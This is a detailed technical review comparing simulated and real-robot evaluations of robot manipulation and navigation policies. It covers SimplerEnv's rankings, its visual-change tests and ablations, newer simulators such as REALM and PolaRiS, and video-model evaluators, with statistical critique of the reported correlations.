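Choosing a checkpoint usually means choosing between similar versions of one policy. The experiment includes only one nontrivial choice of this kind, between RT-1 (15%) and RT-1 (Converged). In simulation, the converged checkpoint scored higher on the can, object-moving and drawer tasks. On real robots, it scored 5 points higher on the object-moving task and 7 points higher on the drawer task, but 7 points lower on the can task. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SimplerEnv can distinguish between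 similar checkpoints, though good evidence that it can tell a competent policy from a poor one.

### The success rates themselves

The real and simulated success rates on the Google Robot differ by an average of 12 percentage points across 24 pairs. The simulated rate is lower in 18 pairs and higher in four. Lower simulated rates would be expected if the rendered arms and cans look slightly different from those in the policies' training data.

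Real and simulated outcomes differed significantly in eight of the 24 pairs under the Kruskal-Wallis test: three on the can task, three on moving objects and two on the drawers. There was no significant difference on the apple task, but each policy had only 27 real episodes there, so this is weak evidence that the rates match. RT-1-X scored 40.7% on the real robot and 21.3% in simulation on that task, a gap that would matter to most users if it were not due to chance.

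The WidowX results are harder to interpret because they cover only three policies, RT-1-X, Octo-Base and the smaller Octo-Small. The reported averages are an r of 0.890 and an MMRV of 0.014, but four of the eight measures averaged count partial success, such as grasping the spoon without putting it on the towel. For completed tasks alone, r averages 0.848 and MMRV 0.028.

RT-1-X completed none of its real WidowX episodes, which makes ranking easier. Block stacking has an r of 1.000, but RT-1-X and Octo-Base both scored zero in reality and in simulation, so any nonzero simulated success rate for Octo-Small would have given the same r. The only ranking error was on the carrot task, where Octo-Base succeeded in 25.0% of real episodes and Octo-Small in 8.3%, but in simulation Octo-Base succeeded in 8.3% and Octo-Small in 9.7%.

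### Changing the background, lights, clutter, table and camera

A simulator that ranks policies well in an ordinary scene may still predict other results poorly, so Li and colleagues tested changed scenes separately. In a later example of this problem, *MANIGUARD* (2026) found a correlation of r = 0.91 between simulated and real task success, but only 0.09 between simulated and real rates of safety violations.

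The original SimplerEnv study tested two versions of RT-1, one trained with image augmentation (randomly cropping or recolouring the training images) and one trained without it. It ran both in the rendered variants described earlier, including the two camera changes, and averaged the results over the can and object-moving tasks.

The real figures come from earlier tests of RT-1 policies on a similar robot, not from paired episodes. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran those tests for *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. Their robot picked up six different objects and never had to move one near another. They ran only 12 real episodes for each new light, texture or camera aim, so one more success would raise the success rate by about 8 points.

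The table gives rounded changes in success rate, in percentage points. The "absolute" figures come from the paper's summary, and the "signed" figures are calculated from the success rates in its appendix.

| Change | No augmentation: simulated, absolute | Simulated, signed | Real, absolute | With augmentation: simulated, absolute | Simulated, signed | Real, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
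| Background | 5 | +4 | 3 | 12 | −3 | 17 |
| Lighting | 6 | +6 | 8 | 8 | +4 | 4 |
| Distracting objects | 8 | +5 | 11 | 6 | +3 | 8 |
| Table texture | 14 | −10 | 39 | 19 | −16 | 17 |
| Camera aim | 47 | −47 | 46 | 39 | −39 | 38 |

On the absolute figures, the five changes fall in the same order in simulation and on real robots for the policy without augmentation, with an MMRV of 0 and an r of 0.831. For the other policy, the two orders differ only in that lighting and distracting objects are reversed, and r is 0.970. Turning the camera does by far the most damage in simulation and is also the most damaging change in both sets of real figures.

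The simulator put the changes in the right order but was less accurate about the size of their effects. A new table texture lowered the performance of the policy without augmentation by 38.9 points in reality but only 14.4 in simulation. The texture change was nearly as damaging as the camera change on the real robot, but less than a third as damaging as the camera change in simulation.

The close match for the camera is partly due to averaging. Without augmentation, the simulated drop of 47 points is the average of a 75-point drop on the can task and a 19-point drop on the task of moving objects, where success started at only 47%. The real robot only picked things up, so the can task is the closer comparison, and its 75-point drop is much larger than the real drop of 46 points.

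#### Gains counted as losses

In simulation, the policy without augmentation did better under new lighting than in the base scene, by 5.7 points on average. It picked up the can in 96% of episodes in both the darker and the brighter scene, compared with 92% in the base scene, and its success at moving objects rose from 46.7% in the base scene to 48.3% and 60.0% in the other two. The paper's formula for the change in success keeps the sign, but its summary table takes the absolute value, so the table reports the gain as sensitivity to lighting. The bar chart shows the gain as −0.06, which looks like a loss.

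New backgrounds and changes to the distracting objects also raised this policy's average success in simulation. But in the matching figures for the real robot, Xie and colleagues report that all five changes lowered success. Three of the five changes therefore had the opposite effect in simulation.

The base scene may be part of the cause. On the object-moving task, both policies succeeded more often in six of the nine changed scenes than in the base scene. Chance could explain this for one policy, but seeing it in both suggests that something about the base scene made the task unusually hard. The 13-point rise in success when testing distracting objects on that task has a simpler explanation. The base scene already contained distracting objects, and the simulated test removed them, while the real test replaced them with new ones.

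Ranking the changes by their signed effects raises MMRV for the policy without augmentation from 0 to 0.044, because the background, lighting and distracting objects are no longer in the same order as in the real tests. Pearson r rises slightly, to 0.87. Both measures depend mostly on the two large effects, whose ranks don't change. The test therefore supports the conclusion that turning the camera hurt these policies much more than changing the light did. It gives little support for ranking the mild changes, which differed by only a few episodes in the real tests.

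#### Which policy was which?

The two papers also differ on how the policy tested on real robots was trained. Li and colleagues list drops of 2.8, 8.3, 11.1, 38.9 and 45.8 points for the policy without augmentation. Xie and colleagues report the same drops, from a starting rate of 91.7%, for a policy trained with both random crops and colour distortions. One of the papers may have mislabelled its results.

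If the labels on the real-robot columns are swapped, r is 0.92 for the policy without augmentation and 0.85 for the one with it, rather than the published 0.83 and 0.97. The correlation is high under either labelling because camera changes have the largest effect in every column. This weakens the support for the paper's further claim that SimplerEnv captures the effect of augmentation, since r is high even when one policy's simulated results are paired with the other's real results.

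Li and colleagues also separate plain table colours from patterned textures. Averaged over both policies, plain colours lowered success by 2% in simulation and 4% in reality, while patterns lowered it by 24% and 25%. This contrast is plausible and would be useful to testers, but the real-robot figures don't match the summary table, where new textures lower the two policies' success by 39 and 17 points. The average of those losses, 28 points, is more than the reported loss for either type of texture.

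### Wrapping the arm in gift paper

In simulation, Octo-Base never picked up the can when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the colour schemes copied from real images. RT-1-X's success rate varied much less, from 50.7% to 65.3%. In the most persuasive test of changed appearance, Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper to see whether Octo-Base would also be the more sensitive policy on the real robot.

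| Policy | Simulated range over arm colours | Real, ordinary arm | Real, wrapped arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 50.7% to 65.3% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| Octo-Base | 0% to 29.3% | 29.3% | 0% |

Octo-Base lost all its successes and RT-1-X lost about a third. Here the simulated result came first and prompted a real-robot experiment that could have contradicted it, so this is better evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards.

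The simulator's prediction was about which policy was more sensitive, and whether it held depends on how sensitivity is measured. In percentage points, the real drops were close, at 29 for Octo-Base and 24 for RT-1-X, but Octo-Base fell to zero, so its drop could not have been larger. The simulator also understated the effect on RT-1-X, whose success varied by 15 points between the simulated colours. The real and simulated changes were not equivalent, however, because wrapping paper adds patterns as well as colour. With two policies and one task, the test shows that a simulator can reveal a weakness worth checking on the robot, but not how often the robot would turn out to share it.

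### How much realism the ranking needs

Li and colleagues then removed or altered parts of SimplerEnv to see which ones mattered.

#### Control

For the can task, they replaced the arm's tuned stiffness and damping with two poorer settings. The tuned arm had a control loss (the sum of its average position and rotation errors) of 0.131 and an MMRV of 0.031. The poorer settings had losses of 0.267 and 0.432, and MMRVs of 0.070 and 0.100. The ranking became worse as the arm followed the recorded movements less accurately, which supports the effort spent on system identification. Even with the worst setting, the simulation ranked the policies far better than validation error did, which had an MMRV of 0.412 on the same task.

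#### Visual matching

For the drawers, they switched the photographic background, the corrected drawer texture and the corrected arm colours on and off. The detailed results list the three policies in this test as RT-1 (Converged), RT-1 (15%) and RT-1-X, but the main text names RT-1 (Begin) instead of RT-1 (15%).

| Background photograph | Drawer texture | Arm colours | MMRV | Average gap from real success |
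|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.087 | 27 points |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.087 | 33 points |
| Yes | No | No | 0.087 | 20 points |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.142 | 25 points |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.050 | 14 points |

Using all three halved the average gap, but some partial combinations did no better than plain rendering, and some did worse. Li and colleagues suggest that a scene with mismatched parts can impair a policy's performance more than one that looks uniformly artificial. If so, a tester who improves only the table, for example, may make the simulation less accurate.

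The improvement in MMRV is much less secure, because it depends on whether the simulator ranks RT-1 (Converged) above RT-1-X at closing drawers. With everything matched, their success rates are 88.9% and 85.1%, or 24 and 23 successes out of 27, so the order depends on one episode. In the main comparison, which averages over four arm colours, RT-1-X is ahead, 89.1% to 86.1%. The ablation is therefore good evidence that visual matching brings simulated success closer to real success, but poor evidence that it improves the ranking.

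#### Mass and friction

SimplerEnv uses estimates of mass and friction, so the team tested 16 combinations of can mass, from 10 to 80 grams, and gripper friction, over an eightfold range. MMRV was 0.031 every time, and r stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, so a badly chosen mass probably did not cause the reversed order at the top of the can task. Varying the friction of the cabinet's joints 16-fold left r between 0.903 and 0.941, and MMRV rose from 0.055 to 0.105 at only one of the six settings.

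Individual success rates did change by up to 15%. Rough physical estimates seem good enough for ranking policies on these simple tasks with rigid objects. They are less suitable for measuring robustness, because an error of that size is larger than the simulated effect of changing the lights. A tester can reduce the problem by keeping the physics fixed while changing the scene, but the drop in success might differ at another friction value.

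#### A different simulator

The team also rebuilt the can and object-moving tasks in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and ran five of the six policies there, using variant aggregation. The average r was 0.919, compared with 0.923 in the original SAPIEN simulator, and MMRV was 0.058, down from 0.082. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of physics simulator is not critical for tasks like these.

That holds for the ranking but not for the success rates. RT-1 (Converged) picked up the can in 89.8% of episodes in SAPIEN and 41.0% in Isaac Sim, against 85.3% on the real robot. On the task of moving objects, its success rate was 50.0% in SAPIEN and 15.0% in Isaac Sim. Isaac Sim differs from SAPIEN in both rendering and physics, so either could be the cause. A success rate that starts at 15% can fall by at most 15 percentage points when the scene is changed, which leaves little room to measure robustness.

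## Later comparisons of simulated and real results

The policies that Li and colleagues moved from SAPIEN to Isaac Sim were trained on recordings of real robots, so neither simulator had shaped their behaviour. But a policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. Researchers in robot navigation encountered this problem years ago, and it matters again now that many teams fine-tune VLAs on simulated demonstrations before testing them.

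### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation policies, all trained in the Habitat simulator, in a real room and in scanned copies of it. The policies steered a small wheeled robot towards a goal given as a distance and a direction, and an episode succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The team arranged cardboard boxes in the room in three ways, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, and ran the same routes in the real room and in the scans. The 405 real episodes took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

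With Habitat settings similar to those of a 2019 research competition, the Pearson r between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along any obstacle it hit, while the real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Many game engines allow sliding because it makes a character easier to steer. The policies had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, and the software measured each slide as a straight line, even where that line passed through a wall.

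On a second score, which gives more credit for shorter routes, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.77 in simulation and 0.61 on the real robot. The six trained without it averaged 0.63 and 0.55, so simulation inflated their scores about half as much.

The team looked for the settings that gave the highest correlation, trying sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, no sliding and no random error, raised r to 0.84 for success rates and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the route score. The number of policy pairs in the wrong order fell from nine of 36 to five. These figures are probably slightly too favorable, because the team chose among 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same room. But turning sliding off also makes physical sense, and *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation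 Agents* (2020) turned it off too so that its simulated results would better predict real ones.

The correlation also depended on the quality of the scan. It fell by 23% when the team deleted 5% of the small triangles that made up the scanned surfaces.

### Five policies in three simulators

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared SimplerEnv and two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, with the same real robot. VLA-Arena is a benchmark with graded difficulty levels that runs on the MuJoCo physics engine. REALM runs on Isaac Sim and imitates the real DROID set-up, a Franka arm with a wrist camera and an external camera.

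The team ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. Three were pi models (pi-0, pi-0.5 and pi-0-FAST) and two were versions of GR00T (N1.6 and N1.7). Pi-0-FAST is a version of pi-0 that generates its movements piece by piece, much as a language model generates words. The team tested four kinds of change:

- vision, meaning blur, contrast and the colour and condition of the light
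- layout, meaning where the objects are
- language, meaning how the instruction is worded
- behaviour, meaning an unfamiliar object to handle

The study ran 20 simulated episodes and 5 real ones for each combination of policy, task and change, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes. A policy's real success rate under one kind of change is therefore based on about 45 episodes.

The table gives the Pearson r between simulated and real success rates.

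| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 0.701 | 0.420 | 0.086 | not tested | 0.402 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.241 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 0.814 | 0.725 |
| REALM | 0.672 | 0.865 | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.785 |

SimplerEnv has the lowest average, and its lack of a behaviour test does not explain the gap. Over the three kinds of change that all the simulators share, SimplerEnv averages 0.40, VLA-Arena 0.70 and REALM 0.75.

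SimplerEnv does much better on visual changes alone, where its correlation with real results (r) is about the same as REALM's. It was the only one of the three to rank GR00T N1.7 first under visual changes, as the real tests did, while the other two ranked pi-0.5 first. REALM's ranking errors were less serious, with an MMRV of 0.046 against 0.102 for SimplerEnv. With only five policies, small differences between these figures mean little.

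SimplerEnv ranked GR00T N1.6 two places too high under all three kinds of change. This consistency suggests a cause specific to that policy rather than chance errors in separate tests. For example, SimplerEnv's images may affect GR00T N1.6 less than they affect other policies.

#### How the team adapted SimplerEnv

Neither of SimplerEnv's two robots matches DROID. The team built or selected tasks that corresponded to the real ones and added perturbations a simulator lacked. For newly built tasks, it recorded demonstrations by remote control and fine-tuned every policy on the same recordings. It left two rotation tasks out of SimplerEnv because there was too little suitable training data.

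The paper does not specify which robot arm it simulated in SimplerEnv. This matters because SimplerEnv's pasted photographs suit a fixed scene camera, while the DROID policies normally also use a wrist camera. The average of 0.402 is therefore a result for an adapted SimplerEnv with newer policies, not a repeat of the 2024 comparison, but it shows that the high correlations from 2024 don't automatically carry over to a new robot.

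The paper does not list camera angle among its visual changes. The r of 0.701 is therefore evidence about blur, contrast and lighting, but not about a turned or moved camera, which lowers performance more than any other change in most of the simulated experiments described earlier.

#### Which changes hurt most

A simulator can rank policies well and still give misleading results about their weaknesses. The team checked for this with the normalised sensitivity score explained earlier, which is 0 for the change that hurts a policy least and 1 for the change that hurts it most.

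On the real robot, visual changes had an average score of 0.008 and were the least damaging kind of change for nearly every policy. Their average score was 0.000 in REALM and 0.095 in VLA-Arena, but 0.540 in SimplerEnv. SimplerEnv's scale covers only three kinds of change, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. Leaving unfamiliar objects out of the real results would raise the scores for layout and language, but the vision score would probably stay close to zero.

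A developer relying on this version of SimplerEnv would therefore have picked the right policy for changed lighting but wrongly concluded that changed lighting was a serious weakness. They would probably have wasted effort collecting demonstrations under new lighting when the robot needed practice with new layouts and objects.

The team argues more generally that simulators which rank policies correctly also tend to make them fail in realistic ways. That is plausible, but the evidence is a trend across three simulators, and the team calculated both measures from the same success rates.

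It also tested whether mismatched objects could explain the differences between simulators. In REALM, it replaced the banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. This changed the success rates but not the ranking of the policies. Small differences in the objects are therefore less likely to have caused the disagreement, although the check covers one task in one simulator.

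### Scanning the test scene

The pasted photograph is the main obstacle to testing camera changes in SimplerEnv. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the photograph with a three-dimensional scan. They film the scene for two to five minutes and use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, partly transparent coloured discs. Software adjusts the position, size and colour of the discs until pictures rendered from them match the video frames. The scan can be rendered from new positions, so it can supply images for a wrist camera that moves with the arm.

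The discs provide only the appearance, so the software also extracts a solid surface from the scan and loads it into Isaac Sim for the physics. The team scans the robot separately and attaches its discs to the matching segments of the simulated arm so that they move with it. A generative model builds each movable object from a few photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. SimplerEnv's retouching and hand modelling take far longer.

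A scan makes it easy to move the camera but not to change the light, because the discs, like SimplerEnv's photographs, have the original light and shadows built into their colours. New camera positions also have limits, because the software has to guess at any surface the video did not show.

#### Agreement in unaltered scenes

Jain and colleagues made six pairs of real and simulated scenes at two universities, with tasks such as stacking blocks and putting tape in a container. They compared pi-0, pi-0-FAST, pi-0.5 and a simpler relative of pi-0-FAST, running 20 real and 50 simulated episodes of each policy in each scene. The correlation (r) between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. None of these tests changed the lighting, textures or camera angle, so the agreement applies to performance without such changes. The scanned scenes would suit camera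 tests well, but those tests still need to be done, by moving both the real and the virtual camera and comparing how much performance drops.

The high correlations also depended on first fine-tuning the policies on simulated images. Without this fine-tuning, the simulated results correlated too poorly with the real ones to rank the policies accurately.

#### Is the problem the picture or the physics?

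To find out why unadapted policies did worse in simulation, Jain and colleagues mixed real and simulated parts in the same episode, using pi-0-FAST.

In one arrangement, the policy saw real camera images but its commands moved the simulated arm, and the real arm then copied the simulated arm's position. Performance did not drop. In the other, the policy saw simulated images while its commands moved the real arm, and the simulated arm copied the real arm's position. Performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. The team concludes that visual appearance is the main source of error.

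The experiment is good evidence that the simulated arm moves realistically, but it does not fully separate the effects of appearance from those of physics. The real gripper touched real objects in the first arrangement, while in the second the team judged success in the simulator, where a simulated gripper touched simulated objects. The 25% drop could therefore result from unrealistic grasping and slipping as well as unrealistic images.

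#### Scenery without substance

In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) use similar scans to produce training data for a new workplace. Their software finds the robot in the scan and works out the scale from its known dimensions. It then plans movements for a task described in words, checks in simulation that they succeed, and renders them as demonstrations. To check that the scanned scene can reliably stand in for the real one, the team tests the same policies in simulation and on the real robot, following SimplerEnv's method.

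DREAM simulates the physics of only the robot, the movable objects and a flat supporting surface. The rest of the scan affects only how the scene looks. This avoids the difficult job of turning a whole room into solid shapes, but the simulated arm can pass through a shelf that would stop a real one. Comparing real and simulated images would not reveal this flaw. As with Habitat's sliding, a route that works in simulation may be blocked in reality. The risk is low at an open table and higher in a crowded cupboard.

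### Fine-tuning a policy for the simulator

Fine-tuning a policy on simulated demonstrations can bring its simulated results closer to its real ones by adapting it to rendered images. The three-simulator study tested this in REALM. After fine-tuning, average r rose from 0.785 to 0.878, and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. The average error in the sensitivity scores also fell, from 0.110 to 0.041, so the simulator showed more accurately which changes reduced each policy's performance.

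The team tried fine-tuning the policies on 5, 10 and 20 simulated demonstrations per task, and 10 gave the best agreement between simulated and real results. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but its sensitivity scores were less realistic than with no fine-tuning. The team suggests that the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks, which made them less responsive to changes such as a reworded instruction.

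Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different training method. They used about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 scenes that shared no objects or tasks with the test scenes. Each training batch was 10% simulated examples and 90% original real recordings. A few hundred training steps improved the correlation, and 1,000 steps gave consistently good results over five repeats, but training for much longer worsened the agreement between simulated and real results. The correlation improved without demonstrations of the test tasks, and adding them brought little or no benefit. This supports the idea that the policies mainly need to adjust to the images.

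The practical difficulty is knowing when to stop fine-tuning. In both studies, the researchers found the best amount by comparing simulated results with real ones. A laboratory that has real results for several policies can do the same and use that amount for later policies. Without real results, it would have to use an amount chosen for a different robot or simulator.

Fine-tuning also complicates robustness tests, because the fine-tuned copy is not the policy that will run on the real robot. Training on simulated scenes could make the copy more robust than the original if the lighting varies widely, or less robust if it varies little. Either way, the fine-tuning would affect the measured drop in performance. A tester can check for this by running both policies on the real robot under the same changes, at least for a few conditions.

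### What the newer simulators have been compared with

High correlations between simulated and real results can come from quite different tests. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) used matching altered scenes in simulation and reality. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) compared results from a very large collection of simulated rooms with real results from other laboratories.

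| Simulator | Policies | Real results used | Visual changes in the comparison? | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | pi-0, pi-0-FAST, GR00T N1.5 | Nearly 800 matched pairs of episodes on seven tasks | Yes | Strong correlation in every setting (p < 0.001) |
| PolaRiS | pi-0, pi-0-FAST, pi-0.5 and a simpler relative | 20 episodes per policy in each of six matched scenes | No | Average r of 0.9 |
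| MolmoSpaces, picking task | pi models | 752 picking trials from RoboArena, in unmatched scenes | No | r of 0.96 |

#### REALM

REALM's comparison is the most relevant of the three to changed scenes. It covered five visual and behavioural changes, and REALM reports strong agreement for each. The simulated scene was a "digital cousin" of the laboratory, meaning that it resembled the laboratory without copying every detail.

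The team put most of its effort into the arm's movements. It rebuilt the DROID controller in the simulator, then tuned 14 values, one for friction and one for motor inertia at each of the seven joints. The tuning minimised

*L* = Σᵢ Σₜ ‖*q*real − *q*sim‖²,

where *q* is the list of seven joint angles at moment *t* of recording *i*. SimplerEnv's equivalent compares the position and orientation of the hand. REALM used only three recordings, because the simulator had to replay each one many times.

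REALM scores partial progress, so a robot that reaches, grasps and lifts an object but never puts it in the bowl still gets credit. This scoring provides more information from each episode, but the published correlation measures agreement on progress, and agreement on completed tasks could be lower. In the three-simulator study, which used success rates and different policies, REALM's r under visual changes was lower, at 0.672.

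To show that the simulated images are realistic, Sedlacek and colleagues replayed the same movement in simulation and in the real world and compared maps of which parts of the image pi-0 responded to. The similarity was 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical. This is hard to interpret without knowing the score for two unrelated scenes, which would also be above zero because the weights behind the maps are never negative.

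After this validation, the team ran about 4,000 simulated episodes per policy with 15 kinds of change. Blur and contrast had the smallest effect, lighting had the second smallest, and camera viewpoint ranked eighth. Moving the camera improved progress in some cases. The policies' training data contained an unusually wide range of viewpoints, which may be why the camera mattered less than in LIBERO-Plus.

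The size of these effects needs some care. REALM measures them by

√[average of (*r*changed − *r*nominal)²],

where *r* is average progress from 0 to 1 for one policy on one task. Like an average of absolute changes, this score is positive even when only chance is at work. Each *r* comes from 25 episodes. If progress in single episodes has a standard deviation of 0.35, for example, chance alone would produce an effect of about

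0.35 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.10.

Every visual change had a measured effect of at least 0.12. On that assumption, a measured effect of 0.12 would correspond to a true effect of only about 0.07. The ranking of the effects by size is more reliable than the numbers.

#### MolmoSpaces

MolmoSpaces contains more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. Its correlation of r = 0.96 is between scores on a simulated picking task and scores from RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test policies on real robots. The two evaluations used different rooms, objects and scoring. In simulation, a policy succeeded if it lifted the object at least 1 cm, while RoboArena gave partial credit.

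The simulated and real results agree despite these differences, which suggests that ranking policies in general doesn't require exact copies of the test scenes. It also means that the correlation cannot validate any particular scene or change. Kim and colleagues report positive but less certain correlations for opening and closing furniture, for which there were fewer real episodes.

The simulated gap between policies also depended on how the testers worded the instruction. Pi-0 came within 1% of pi-0.5 when the wording was common in the DROID training data, but trailed by 14% otherwise. A benchmark with one fixed wording could therefore make two policies look nearly equal or far apart, and how well it matched real results would partly depend on that wording.

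Kim and colleagues tested visual changes only in simulation. Varying the brightness of the light had little effect. Covering the wrist camera cut pi-0.5's success rate to 2%, while covering the outside camera cut it to 20%. This fits the evidence from LIBERO-Plus that pi-0.5 relies heavily on its wrist camera, but the RoboArena comparison can't be used to check the size of either drop.

#### X2Real

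X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes 44 tasks that test abilities such as memory, tool use and two-arm coordination. The company adjusted its simulated arms until they followed real ones to within millimetres, and reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores.

That figure is for a single model trained only on real data, so it apparently compares results across tasks rather than across policies. A high correlation across tasks shows that tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality, but not that simulation can identify the better of two policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 80%, 50% and 20% of the time on three real tasks, and policy B succeeds 70%, 40% and 10%. If A's scores are 20 points lower in simulation and B's are unchanged, each policy's simulated and real scores correlate perfectly across tasks, but B beats A on every task in simulation.

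X2Real also varies the background, lights and table surface, and for some tasks the camera's position and lens settings. The best of the four policies in its simulated tests fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. Because the unfamiliar conditions can also include new objects, layouts and instructions, the drop does not measure visual robustness.

### SimplerEnv as a leaderboard

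Developers of new VLAs now often use SimplerEnv as a standalone benchmark. They train a model on the public RT-1 or BridgeData V2 recordings, run the simulated tasks, and publish the success rate beside those of rival models. They can do this without testing the same policy on a real robot, which differs from the suite's original purpose.

Such scores can be noisy. The four WidowX tasks have 24 starting arrangements each, for a total of 96 episodes. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, its average score over those episodes has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If a developer tests ten checkpoints with that same success rate once each and publishes the best result, the published score will be about 8 points too high on average. Another laboratory that repeated the test with new random seeds would probably get a lower score, even if neither made a mistake. Reports should give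 the number of checkpoints tried and the number of repeated runs.

Most current VLAs also use a wrist camera, which SimplerEnv cannot support because its backgrounds are pasted in. Its scores for models such as pi-0.5 therefore come from versions that use only the scene camera.

Jain and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from LIBERO, a popular benchmark, and ran 4,500 simulated episodes with each. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish policies whose performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. X Square Robot adds that keeping scenes and random seeds fixed lets developers tune a policy to the test. Its own benchmark keeps training and test scenes separate and can generate new test scenes over time, which makes memorisation harder but also makes old and new scores harder to compare.

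### Generated images and video

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) predict a policy's success rate under altered conditions without building a scene or running new episodes, real or simulated. They use a generative model to edit camera images from ordinary episodes, for example by changing the lighting. A detector fitted to the policy then measures how unusual the edited images are for that policy, and they base their prediction on this measurement. Across more than 500 real trials in twelve altered conditions, the average difference between predicted and real success rates was just under 19 percentage points.

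An error of that size is acceptable for finding severe weaknesses to check on the robot, but it is too large for measuring the few points that a policy such as pi-0.5 loses under new lighting in LIBERO-Plus.

Editing an image can also change more than the tester intended. When darkening a room, the model might shift a mug by a few centimetres, redraw its handle or blur the gripper. The policy would then be reacting to a different scene, but the tester would blame the lighting. If the model edits the images from two cameras separately, the light may come from the left in one and from the right in the other. Comparing the outlines of objects before and after the edit would catch changes to the objects but not inconsistent lighting.

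Video models can replace the simulator for a whole episode. The policy receives an image and outputs a movement, the model predicts the next image from that movement, and the cycle repeats. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team did this with a version of its video model Veo. The team also edited the starting images to add new objects, backgrounds and distracting items. It compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight checkpoints and five tasks on a two-armed robot. The video model predicted which checkpoints would perform better and which kinds of change would reduce performance more. The comparison with real trials was larger than SimplerEnv's original one, but the same developer made all the policies and the video model.

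Jain and colleagues had much less success with Ctrl-World, an open video model. People scored the generated episodes, but many were hard to judge because the model often invented events when the robot touched an object. Ctrl-World clearly misranked some policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. Jain and colleagues consider the results with other video models promising, but only for a narrower range of scenes.

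Sedlacek and colleagues also object that a video model, unlike a conventional simulator, generally lacks separate settings for properties such as the mass of an object and the brightness of a lamp. A tester who asks for a darker scene therefore cannot be sure that nothing else has changed. There is also nothing that forces the generated events to obey physics.

A video model can reverse the ranking of two policies if it generates events that would not happen in reality. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of real episodes and narrowly misses the object in 10%, while policy B succeeds in 50% and narrowly misses in 40%. If the model shows half of the near misses as successful grasps, A scores 65% and B scores 70%. The same error can hide the effect of a visual change. If dim light makes a policy narrowly miss objects it would otherwise grasp, and the model shows many of those misses as successful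 grasps, the policy will look more robust than it is.

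## Tests on physical robots in changed scenes

Researchers judge a simulator by how well its results match those from real robots, but trials on real robots take so much manual work that most hardware studies cover few conditions and repeat each one only a few times.

### One change at a time

Li and colleagues checked SimplerEnv's changed scenes against real-robot results from Xie and colleagues, who varied five features of a scene separately. The robot had one arm, a two-fingered gripper and cameras in its head, and it had to pick a named object off a cabinet top. Its policy used RT-1's design and had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations, all recorded with the head at the same angle.

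The team covered a clear acrylic wall behind the cabinet with patterned paper to change the background, and covered the cabinet top with the same kinds of paper to change the table texture. Bright LED lamps with coloured filters tinted the scene and cast new shadows. The team turned the robot's head to change the camera view. In each new scene, the robot tried to pick up each of six objects twice, for 12 trials per scene. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

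| Condition | New versions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scene | none | 11 of 12 | 91.7% |
| Background | 3 | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 2 | 20 of 24 | 83.3% |
| Distracting objects | 3 | 29 of 36 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 3 | 19 of 36 | 52.8% |
| Camera aim | 2 | 11 of 24 | 45.8% |

The same patterned paper lowered success by 3 percentage points when it was on the wall and by 39 when it was on the cabinet top. A pattern evidently matters much more when it surrounds the object the robot has to grasp.

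The lighting result is much weaker evidence. The policy failed only once in the unaltered scene, and one more failure there would have lowered its success rate to 83.3%, the same as under new lighting.

#### Augmentation and varied data

Xie and colleagues trained the policy in the table with two kinds of image augmentation, random crops and colour distortion. They also trained versions with only one kind and with neither.

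Random crops helped with several factors, especially new camera views and table textures. They help with camera views because they shift objects within the image, much as turning the camera does. The benefit for textures surprised the team, but it may arise because crops make the table's pattern a less reliable guide to where objects are. Colour distortion also helped with new table textures, as one would expect.

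Adding demonstrations of other tasks also helped. Only about 35% of the demonstrations came from the same setting as the tests, and the rest showed the robot doing things like opening a fridge or working a cereal dispenser. In the unaltered scene, a policy trained only on the matching 35% did about as well as one trained on all the demonstrations, but it did clearly worse in the changed scenes.

The team then trained a policy on a random sample of all the recordings, the same size as the matching set. This policy saw far fewer examples of the picking task, yet it handled most changes about as well as the policy trained only on matching recordings. The exception was new distracting objects, where it succeeded 44.4% of the time, against 75.0% for the other policy. Visual variety can apparently make up for a shortage of relevant examples, except when the policy must find the right object among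 distractors.

#### Two changes at once

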